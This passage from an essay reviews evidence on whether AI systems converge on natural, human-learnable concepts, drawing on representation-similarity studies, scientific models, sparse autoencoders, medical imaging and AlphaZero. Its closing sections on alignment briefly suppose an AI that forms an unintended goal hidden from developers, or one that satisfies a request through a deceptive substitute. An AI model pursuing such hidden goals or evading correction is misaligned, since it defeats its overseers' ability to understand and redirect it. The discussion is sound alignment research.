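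Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. It lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they report that the corrected score does not increase systematically with model size. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between items, and they call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

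This is a substantial retreat because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, the proof by Huh and colleagues implies that the distances should agree too. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the contrast between local and global agreement is hard to interpret, because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), by contrast, calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it too notes that the measures give inconsistent results.

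### Larger samples

Even the agreement about neighbours may be rough. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle, so any two networks that can recognise vehicles will pick it. In a collection of millions, two models can find different matches that are both good. A vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption that names the same make of car.

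In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by enlarging the collection of items used to find each model's nearest neighbours. With 1,024 items, a vision model and a language model shared an average of 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million items, they shared 0.8%. Pairs of models with the same kind of input, such as two language models, still had overlaps between 35% and 62% in the larger collections, so using more items doesn't by itself explain the fall.

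The agreement between vision and language remained steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items. One per cent of a collection of 15 million is 150,000 neighbours, enough to cover a broad category. They point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the local agreement that remained after Gröger's correction was also agreement about broad categories.

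They also tested 55 language models, including many released since the original study. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models scored higher than the old ones but agreed with vision models no more than the earlier trend predicted, and usually less. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense questions. They kept the vision models fixed, so better ones might raise the limit on agreement.

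One explanation for the gap is that captions leave things out, so Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to help write much longer ones. Agreement between vision and language models improved as the captions grew to between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off. Measured by RSA, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77 to 85 per cent, so vision and language models do share much of the finer structure.

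This experiment varies an observer's sensors, or at least the form of its data, while the subject matter stays the same. The results suggest that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange many of the details differently. Koepke and colleagues compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that every animal lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. Much of this is compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a natural latent over a picture and its caption would contain only what one can work out from either one alone. Disagreement between models about the broad categories would count more strongly against the hypothesis.

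A more philosophical objection applies to all these scores. If a unit in a network responds to crows and also to black cats in poor light, it could represent "crow", with occasional mistakes, or "small dark animal". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of correlation can't determine which, and that researchers need to look at how a system uses the representation in its tasks. The tested items could have exactly the same neighbours in two networks, and the networks could still apply different concepts to new items.

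### Data that people made

Nearly all of these networks learned from data that people made, which is a bigger difficulty for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A photographer chooses what to photograph, stands at human height and uses a camera that records red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. Captions and web pages contain what their writers thought worth mentioning. The images and text also overlap, because people often write about the same things they photograph.

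A vision model and a language model can therefore agree because both were trained on data recorded from a human point of view. Researchers have varied the architecture, size and training objective of their networks, and switched between pictures and text, but the data have stayed close to the scale, timescale and subject matter of everyday human life. More human data would not remove this problem, because even a network trained on every photograph ever taken would have no photographs of things that nobody thought to photograph.

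Huh and colleagues derived one map of colours from how often colours appear near each other in small photographs and another from a language model's representations of colour words. Both maps resembled the way people perceive differences between colours. This is good evidence that language carries visual information, but both data sources reflect human vision, since the cameras were designed for human eyes and people wrote the words. Images matched to a bee's colour vision might give a different map.

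One can reduce the confound by using data from instruments that detect what people can't. Human scientists still built the instruments and decided where to point them, but the data don't depend on the human senses in the same way.

### Galaxies

Astronomers observe the same galaxy with several instruments. The Subaru telescope's Hyper Suprime-Cam photographs it in visible and near-visible light, and the James Webb Space Telescope photographs it in infrared. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) records only a spectrum, the brightness of the galaxy's light at each wavelength.

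In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave such observations to eleven families of models. They first tested how well they could use each model's representations to predict a galaxy's mass, its rate of star formation relative to its mass, and its redshift, which is how much the expansion of the universe has stretched its light. For each property they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. Larger models generally gave better predictions, although nearly all of them had been trained mainly on everyday images or text rather than galaxies.

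Within a family, models that recovered more of the physics also had more similar neighbours across instruments. This held even for images and spectra, which have no pixels or shapes in common, and according to Borrell and colleagues, the spectrum model had never processed an image. Global agreement, measured by CKA, mostly showed no such trend, as the Aristotelian hypothesis would predict. The researchers also removed the directions associated with the three physical properties from the representations of 21 pairs of models. Agreement fell in every pair, but it didn't fall when they removed random directions, so some of the agreement comes from physics.

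The DINOv3 family of vision models didn't fit the pattern. Its smaller models are trained to imitate one very large "teacher" model. As these students got larger, their neighbours became more like the teacher's and less like those of the other families, even though the students recovered the physics at least as well. Local agreement rose with size in 51 of 69 comparisons among the other families, but in only 9 of 27 for DINOv3. This is evidence that networks with different training targets can become more capable without becoming more alike. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of their later tests, so the trends above don't cover it.

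In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models on matched observations of galaxies and found significant local agreement in all 139 comparisons, after correcting for the search across layers. To test for more than shared neighbours, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts redshift from the representations of one survey's images, and applied it unchanged to the other survey's images of the same galaxies.

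They scored the predictions by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The mean score was 0.50 within a single survey, but every score between surveys was negative, with a median of −1.43. The amount of local agreement didn't predict how badly a formula would do. In all eight comparisons, the layer with the best agreement between surveys was worse for predicting physical properties than a layer chosen for that purpose.

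Both results can be true. If you rotate a map by 90 degrees, every town keeps its neighbours, but the rule that towns nearer the top are further north no longer works. You could correct the rule if you knew about the rotation. Similarly, a formula can fail when reused unchanged even if one representation can be translated into the other, and Duraphe and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra training on the new survey improved results. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires only that such a translation exists. But Duraphe and colleagues' result does mean that researchers may not find a familiar quantity in the same place in a new representation, even when the overlap score is high.

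The two astronomy studies vary the sensors far more than a comparison of two cameras would. But they hold the objects fixed, and most of the networks were trained on photographs taken by people. Borrell and colleagues had to convert the infrared measurements into red, green and blue pictures for the models to process them. The study of spectra comes closest to removing the human vantage point, and it also found a link between agreement and physics.

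### Molecules, materials and proteins

Chemists can describe a molecule to a neural network in several ways, such as a string of letters and symbols that lists the atoms and bonds, or the position of every atom in three dimensions. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models that take inputs like these, including models of proteins and a few general language models.

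For small molecules, models that used strings and models that used atomic positions had substantially similar representations, more similar than those of Huh's language and vision models. The similarity was even greater between protein models that used sequences and those that used structures. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones had representations closer to those of the most accurate model. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts these results for observers that differ in their sensors and become more capable.

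Training data still mattered a great deal. For familiar materials, two models with different architectures but the same training data agreed more than two models with the same architecture but different data. One family of models, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but agreed only weakly with the other good models. Wentworth could reply that MACE-OFF is not capable enough in general. One of the models it disagreed with did much better on a broader chemical benchmark, which is independent evidence for that reply.

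When Edamadaka and colleagues tested models of materials on large molecules unlike anything in their training data, nearly all the models performed poorly. Their representations became more alike by global measures because they all left out the same important information, and the models now grouped by architecture rather than by training data. If two observers both ignore nearly everything about an object, their descriptions of it will match, but that agreement doesn't make either description natural.

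These data are further from human perception than photographs are, since no one can see the atoms in a molecule, but they still depend on human ideas. Chemists chose to describe matter as atoms and bonds before any network learned from it, and many of the energies came from quantum-theory calculations rather than measurements. The study varies the input format, the training data and the architecture, but a shared human theory determines what counts as an atom.

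### A network that predicts orbits

The experiments so far have varied the data more than the tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a single narrow task, predicting where each planet in a simulated solar system would be next. Its predictions were very accurate.

Newton's law of gravitation explains the orbits compactly: the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and to 1/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them. If the network had learned to model the orbits with this law, it should have needed only a little extra training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it that training, but it predicted the forces poorly. When they searched for the simplest formula that fit its predictions, the result looked nothing like Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems led to different formulas.

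The network had all the data it needed to infer forces, because one can calculate accelerations from a planet's successive positions. But its task didn't require it to represent them. An undisturbed planet keeps retracing the same ellipse, so its earlier positions are enough to predict its later ones. Johannes Kepler described the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. In the terms of condensation, none of the questions the network had to answer was about force, and it answered them with a separate shortcut for each kind of orbit.

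The network and a physicist who studies the same positions have the same world and observables but different questions to answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't by itself lead an observer to the concepts that people consider fundamental. It is weaker evidence against Wentworth, who expects convergence only among fairly general-purpose systems. To test his view, researchers could train the network on many problems in mechanics, such as tides, collisions and spacecraft with engines, and see whether it then learned new forces more easily. The orbit network might also contain information about forces that a different kind of training would bring out. Vafa and colleagues tested which assumptions it uses when it has few examples, which is when an observer's concepts matter most.

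### Categories in language models

Language models face a much wider range of questions, but they learn from human text. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) compared the categories of such models with those of people, using data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. Participants had sorted more than a thousand items into categories such as birds and furniture, and had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

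When Shani and colleagues grouped the same words by their representations in language models, the groups matched the human categories well above chance. The representations matched people's judgments of how typical each item is of its category much less well. The models' groups were more efficient than the human categories by a measure related to the information bottleneck, perhaps because people use categories for other purposes, such as deciding what to do with an object.

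The broad agreement between language models and people is hard to attribute to the world alone, because a model can learn from text that people call both robins and penguins birds. The mismatch in typicality isn't strong evidence that models have alien concepts, because the Chicago tree experts and novices shared the concept of a tree but disagreed about which trees were good examples. This design compares observers with very different bodies, senses and tasks, but the models can learn people's categories from text.

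### Different dictionaries for the same network

All the comparisons so far are between whole representations. To find individual concepts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and expresses each representation as a combination of just a few of them. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a place name or a programming language.

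The size of the dictionary can affect which features it contains. Suppose a network represents objects in ten colours and ten shapes. A dictionary with 20 entries can describe every object by combining one colour with one shape. A dictionary with 100 entries can have a separate entry for each combination, such as "red square", and needs only one entry per object. Since training rewards descriptions that use few entries, it will favour entries for combinations if the dictionary is large enough to hold them. A researcher with the small dictionary would conclude that the network has a concept of red, while one with the large dictionary might not find that concept.

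In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found this kind of effect in real language models. Larger dictionaries contained information that smaller ones had missed, but many of their features were combinations of simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein could be broken down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that no size of dictionary gives a complete list of basic units.

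The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend even on the random numbers used to start its training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders several times on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only these numbers. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, two runs shared only 30 per cent of them. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to break down the network's activity, not as a definitive list of what the network uses.

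The instability partly depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found that an older type of sparse autoencoder was more consistent than a newer one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reported an average match of 0.80 out of 1 between runs when the design and settings were chosen carefully. Better tools may therefore recover a more stable set of features, but that set could still reflect the tool's biases.

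These experiments change only the researcher's instrument and keep the network, its data and its task the same. If two runs on one network share 30 per cent of their features, a 30 per cent overlap between two different networks doesn't show whether their concepts differ. A fair comparison needs a baseline from repeated runs on the same network, just as Koepke and colleagues compared the agreement between vision and language with the agreement between two vision models.

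## Systems that perceive more than people do, and translating their concepts

A feature could appear in every run on a network and still match no human concept. Systems that do things people can't are a good place to look for such features.

### Information that doctors missed

Radiologists widely believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They regard race as a social category, not a biological one. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and their scores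 stayed high on datasets they hadn't trained on.

Gichoya and colleagues couldn't find out what the networks were using to predict race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, diagnosis and build together reached about 0.65. Removing bone density information made little difference. The networks still did well after the researchers filtered out so much of each X-ray that no anatomy was recognisable, and they stayed above chance on images of 4 by 4 pixels.

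The researchers also divided the X-rays into nine patches. Some patches contained little information about race, but in most cases a single patch was enough to predict it almost as well as the whole image. Race came close to satisfying redundancy over the patches, yet radiologists hadn't noticed it. An expert who looks at all of the data can still miss a variable that is recoverable from nearly every part of it.

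Later studies of heart images suggest more ordinary explanations. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos, including videos from other institutions. They predicted race less accurately and didn't do so reliably at other institutions, and they seemed to infer it from other characteristics that differ between the groups. For MRI scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traced the information about race mostly to areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, and to image flaws called artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images and fell when they cropped closely around it.

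Doctors have always had concepts for fat and artefacts, but they hadn't known that these carried information about race. Chest X-rays are harder to explain this way, because Gichoya's networks also succeeded when all the training images came from one hospital or one kind of equipment. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

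In a similar case, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a network on photographs of the retina, and it told men from women with an AUC of 0.97, although eye specialists had not thought the photographs showed this. Heat maps showed that the network responded to the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, but not how these differed between the sexes.

A network can also learn such information without being trained to. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) describes networks trained to diagnose diseases from X-rays, eye photographs and skin images. The researchers froze everything the networks had learned and trained only a new final stage to predict age, sex and race. The new stage succeeded, so the networks had already encoded that information.

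In all these studies, researchers supplied the label, and the networks found new evidence for a category that people already used. Similarly, *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* describes a model that uses ordinary chest X-rays to estimate lung function, which doctors normally measure with a breathing test. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to find a human concept inside an AI, but they don't help when the AI has a concept that people lack.

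### Events too fast to watch

People can miss a pattern because it happens too fast. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) found 18,520 crashes and spikes in US share prices from 2006 to 2011 that each lasted less than a second and a half. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in trouble. The statistical pattern of the events changed at durations of around a second, which the researchers took as a sign that trading programs were reacting mainly to one another at that speed.

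Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) later looked at even shorter times, using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange. They found that trading firms race each other to act on the same price change about once a minute in each large company's shares, and that a typical race lasts 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

No trader can follow such a race as it happens, but economists easily understood it afterwards. One firm's offer is out of date for a moment, others try to accept it, and the firm tries to cancel it. Something similar can happen to a shopkeeper who misprices goods. The market studies are therefore evidence that people can have the right concept for events that happen too fast for them to follow. They are weak evidence about minds in general, because people designed the markets and wrote the programs.

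### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. It became much stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

Many of AlphaZero's concepts are familiar to people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts emerged during training. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack.

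Schut and colleagues began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves as best. In each position, the search had rated one line of play above some others. They assumed that a concept explained this ranking and that a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the network could represent the concept. They looked for weights that gave the top-rated line a score at least as high as the other lines at every step, or at least as low if the plan was to avoid something. They also kept as many weights as possible at zero to make each concept concise.

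The researchers then tested whether another player could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. They trained a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. When the concept was useful, the first student improved much more than the second. It could learn as much from fifty passes through a small set of examples as from 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training.

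This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues then checked for novelty by comparing how AlphaZero represents positions from its own games and from human games. In one late layer, positions from its own games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games 7,857, about 5 per cent fewer. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games consistently reconstructed it better than those from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates survived both filters.

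Four of the world's best players then took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
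|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. It rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to attack a knight and tempt Black to chase the bishop away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, which later allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That exchange would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

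*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a failure with a concept that involved giving up a pawn to gain space on the board. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed some of the ideas behind it. In the last round, the same player considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it, fearing a reply that AlphaZero rated as a mistake.

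The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is fairly thin. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't have a standard error below about 0.32 by the usual formula. The average gain is still more than twice 0.32, so it probably isn't luck, but seeing AlphaZero's lines may have just encouraged the grandmasters to consider stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. They had no control group for the grandmasters, though they did compare the student networks with ones trained on random positions.

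### Can a capable mind pick up any natural abstraction?

Wentworth told Soto that there are basically no natural abstractions that people couldn't learn if they needed to. The AlphaZero study shows at most that people can learn some concepts they didn't already have, and the researchers chose those concepts because they were teachable.

How much the selection matters depends on what the filters removed. Some of the discarded candidates were probably noise, some applied to only one position, and some were concepts that chess players already know. Losing those is harmless. Others may have been real concepts that the student couldn't learn, and those would count against Wentworth. The published figures don't separate these from the harmless losses. The novelty filter, however, made the test harder for people by removing concepts that resembled what human games contain.

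The student was also an unusual learner, since it was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same architecture and training. It differed from its teacher only in skill. The grandmasters differed from AlphaZero more, but they shared the board, the rules and the aim of winning with it. Given the overlap that McGrath and colleagues found, they also had many of the simpler concepts from which the new ones are built. A critic of Wentworth's had argued that missing prerequisites could make an alien concept impossible to learn in practice. The chess results hardly test that objection, because the learners lacked few prerequisites.

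A fairer test would draw concepts at random from everything that reliably affects AlphaZero's play, including those that failed the teachability filter, and give players much longer to study them. If strong players still couldn't learn most of the rejected concepts, that would count against the claim about *any* abstraction. A defender could still reply that the rejected concepts weren't natural, but checking this would require a separate test of whether they meet the mediation and redundancy conditions.

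Learning to use a concept is also different from being able to describe it. Schut and colleagues say that their descriptions may not capture the concepts fully, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues for coining such words, and calls the AlphaZero concepts alien but learnable. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, stunned Go experts in 2016 with its most famous move, and the paper points out that nobody has yet identified the general concept behind it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Go players have nevertheless improved since then by breaking away from traditional strategies, so people can evidently benefit from a machine's ideas before they can describe them.

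Language models can explain a move in English. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tested such explanations by checking whether the patterns they described also applied to new positions. The best models did surprisingly badly and often relied on superficial features of the board. Having the models first search for reusable patterns nearly tripled the average score, and this method also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi. The poor early scores therefore came partly from how people asked for explanations, and they don't show that the engines' ideas can't be put into words.

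### Finding and redirecting an AI's search

One of Wentworth's hopes for alignment, called retargeting the search, depends on this kind of translation. The plan is to find the process inside a trained AI that searches for ways to achieve a goal, and to replace that goal with one people choose. The new goal has to be written in the AI's own concepts, so the plan works only if the AI has a concept that matches what people mean.

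In their 2024 conversation, Soto asked Wentworth why he wasn't worried that an AI's concepts would depend on its goals. Soto worried less about differences in sensors, because developers can choose which large-scale tasks to train an AI on. But Soto said training might give an AI a goal its developers never intended, such as one about "molecular squiggles". By the time anyone looked inside the AI, some of its concepts might have changed to keep track of the squiggles, and people might not understand those concepts.

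Developers could check the concepts throughout training to try to catch the change early. Soto pointed out that this might take a trillion checks if concepts are very sensitive to goals, though he doubted they are that sensitive. More hopefully, he suggested that an AI trained on everyday human tasks might find it difficult to form a goal about squiggles, or might lack suitable concepts and pursue one so badly that further training would remove it.

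Wentworth answered by applying his argument about general-purpose agents to both the AI and people. A dangerous AI would be general-purpose, so it would probably already track whatever is most broadly relevant in its environment. He thinks this includes most general properties of human beings, though not the properties of each particular person. People could likewise learn about the squiggles.

His answer covers translation in both directions, but the evidence is better for finding human concepts in an AI, which people need to do to write a new goal. The disease networks show that a human category can be recovered from a network trained for something else. According to the theory, an observer with richer sensors and a full explanation of its data also has the information needed to reconstruct a poorer observer's natural latents. In the 2023 version of their study, Schut and colleagues located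 human strategic themes inside AlphaZero and strengthened the corresponding activity, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on those themes. The vectors that identified a theme most accurately helped the most. This is a long way from replacing a goal, but it shows that people can find a human concept in a system trained without human games and use it to change what the system does.

To read an AI's old goal, people have to understand the AI's concept of it, which they may lack. Wentworth's plan seems to avoid this problem because it overwrites the old goal. A participant in the discussion of Soto's conversation objected that you can't tell what to overwrite, or whether you have broken something else, until you have identified the original target. The AlphaZero study is the best evidence on whether people can understand an AI's concepts, but it covers only a few selected concepts in a small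 world with known rules.

A match can also be less exact than it looks. One critic of the hypothesis imagined asking an AI to make diamonds. If the AI's concept of diamond includes only what is noticeable from a distance, such as hardness, shine and density, it might make a cheaper material with the same properties but a different atomic structure. People and the AI would have agreed about every diamond they had examined. Wentworth replied that information about internal structure also spreads, since many separate objects share the same structure and it persists over time. An AI that had studied chemistry would have good reason to include the atomic structure in its concept. The critic's example is still a good reason to test a translated concept on unfamiliar cases, because a powerful search is likely to find them.

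### Predictive concepts and human values

Human values are the concept that people would most like to find in an AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth quotes Yudkowsky describing an AI's thoughts as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Yudkowsky's 2024 reply to that essay was more moderate and allowed that humans and AIs could share thoughts about electrons. He expected "noticeable alignments" with human concepts in purely predictive matters, less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and much less on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the thinker's own internal workings.

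He counts both human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as heavily reflective. He thinks a concept is hard to share if you need to be built like a human to see where its edges are, and that people often don't notice they are relying on their human makeup. His dividing line therefore isn't quite between prediction and values. He added that he probably disagreed with Wentworth more about whether current methods could reliably point an AI at any goal, even if a good translation existed.

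Others replied that an AI will need a concept of human values to predict the world, because so much of the world depends on what people do. One commenter argued that predicting people takes less computation if they are modelled as pursuing goals than if their neurons are modelled. He extended this to the values people would reach after further thought. Knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps in predicting students' mistakes, and he argued that a system would similarly be better at predicting people's attempts to explain their ideals if it knew the ideals they were trying to explain. A sceptic objected that there may be no right answer, since what people do often conflicts with what they say they value.

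Wentworth accepted much of Yudkowsky's point about a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use a concept such as "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way people do, but thought it might still have the concept as part of its model of people. That could be enough for alignment, as long as nobody assumes that the AI cares about the concept. He also wants to use a powerful AI first for science and engineering, which should require few reflective concepts. He now suspects that corrigibility can be defined without referring to anyone's internal workings.

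The disagreement is therefore narrower than the phrase "utterly alien" suggests. Both men expect an AI to share many of people's concepts about the physical world, and neither expects it to have human values just because it can predict them. They disagree about whether the AI's model of people contains something close enough to what people mean by their values that one could point to it.

Wentworth distinguishes the things people care about from their values. He has put the probability that the things are natural abstractions at 85 per cent or more, but is less certain about the values. An AI can observe trees, children and music in the world, but how much weight people give to each is mostly a fact about people. The AI's data also matter. Another participant in these debates expected a mind that studied modern humans to find human values as a natural component of the data, but didn't expect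 this of a mind that studied all animals, or even only prehistoric humans. Language models are well placed to find human values because so much of their training text consists of people arguing about what is good.

### Which parts of a vantage point can people match?

Instruments are the easiest part to match, because people can either build a sensor for whatever the AI detects or limit the data the AI receives. The researchers learned roughly where to look by cropping the heart scans, which is a simple way to limit the data. Limiting the data works best before training, since a network that has already learned from whole images may have concepts for things outside the crop.

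To share observables in the sense the agreement theorem requires, two observers must look at the same data and make nearly the same predictions. AlphaZero and the grandmasters saw identical boards but often disagreed about what would happen next. Studying AlphaZero's continuations helped reduce this disagreement by showing the players which replies it predicted and why a natural-looking move would fail. The same approach could work with other AIs whose predictions people can inspect and check.

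Developers can also choose which questions an AI learns to answer, but an AI given the same task as a person may learn to answer different ones. AlphaZero and a grandmaster both play to win, but AlphaZero learned by playing against an equal and looks for the best move against perfect play. A grandmaster may prefer a slightly worse move that this opponent is likely to answer badly, or a simple one that carries little risk. Schut and colleagues suggest that such differences explain some of the concepts people lacked. An AI can also pick up information it wasn't trained to find, as the disease networks did with race.

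Speed is harder to match directly, but people can record events and study them slowly. In the example of the two bits that flip at different rates, a slow observer with a fast enough recorder could find the bit that it normally misses. But a recording gives people the concept too late to intervene in the recorded event. A regulator who fully understands trading races can stop one that lasts ten millionths of a second only by writing a program to do it, and then depends on that program's version of the concept.

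A system can also plan over longer timescales than people do. Nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded it for winning quickly, so it sometimes chose slow plans where a human player, with limited energy and a clock running, would have simplified the game. Schut and colleagues thought this freedom might produce concepts that people find hard to learn.

Memory may be the hardest difference to overcome. The layer in which Schut and colleagues found many of their concepts uses 16,384 numbers to represent a single chess position. They looked for concepts that used few of those numbers, and a concept that needed thousands would probably have been excluded. As they point out, people can't acquire AlphaZero's computing power, but they can sometimes learn an idea that took that power to find. This works if the idea is small once found.

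People can store the details of larger concepts outside their heads, as biologists do with a genome. Someone who wanted to redirect an AI's search might not need to hold the target concept in mind at all if they could locate it and test it on enough examples. The tests would have to include the unusual cases that a strong search is likely to reach, and a person with limited memory may not be able to identify them.
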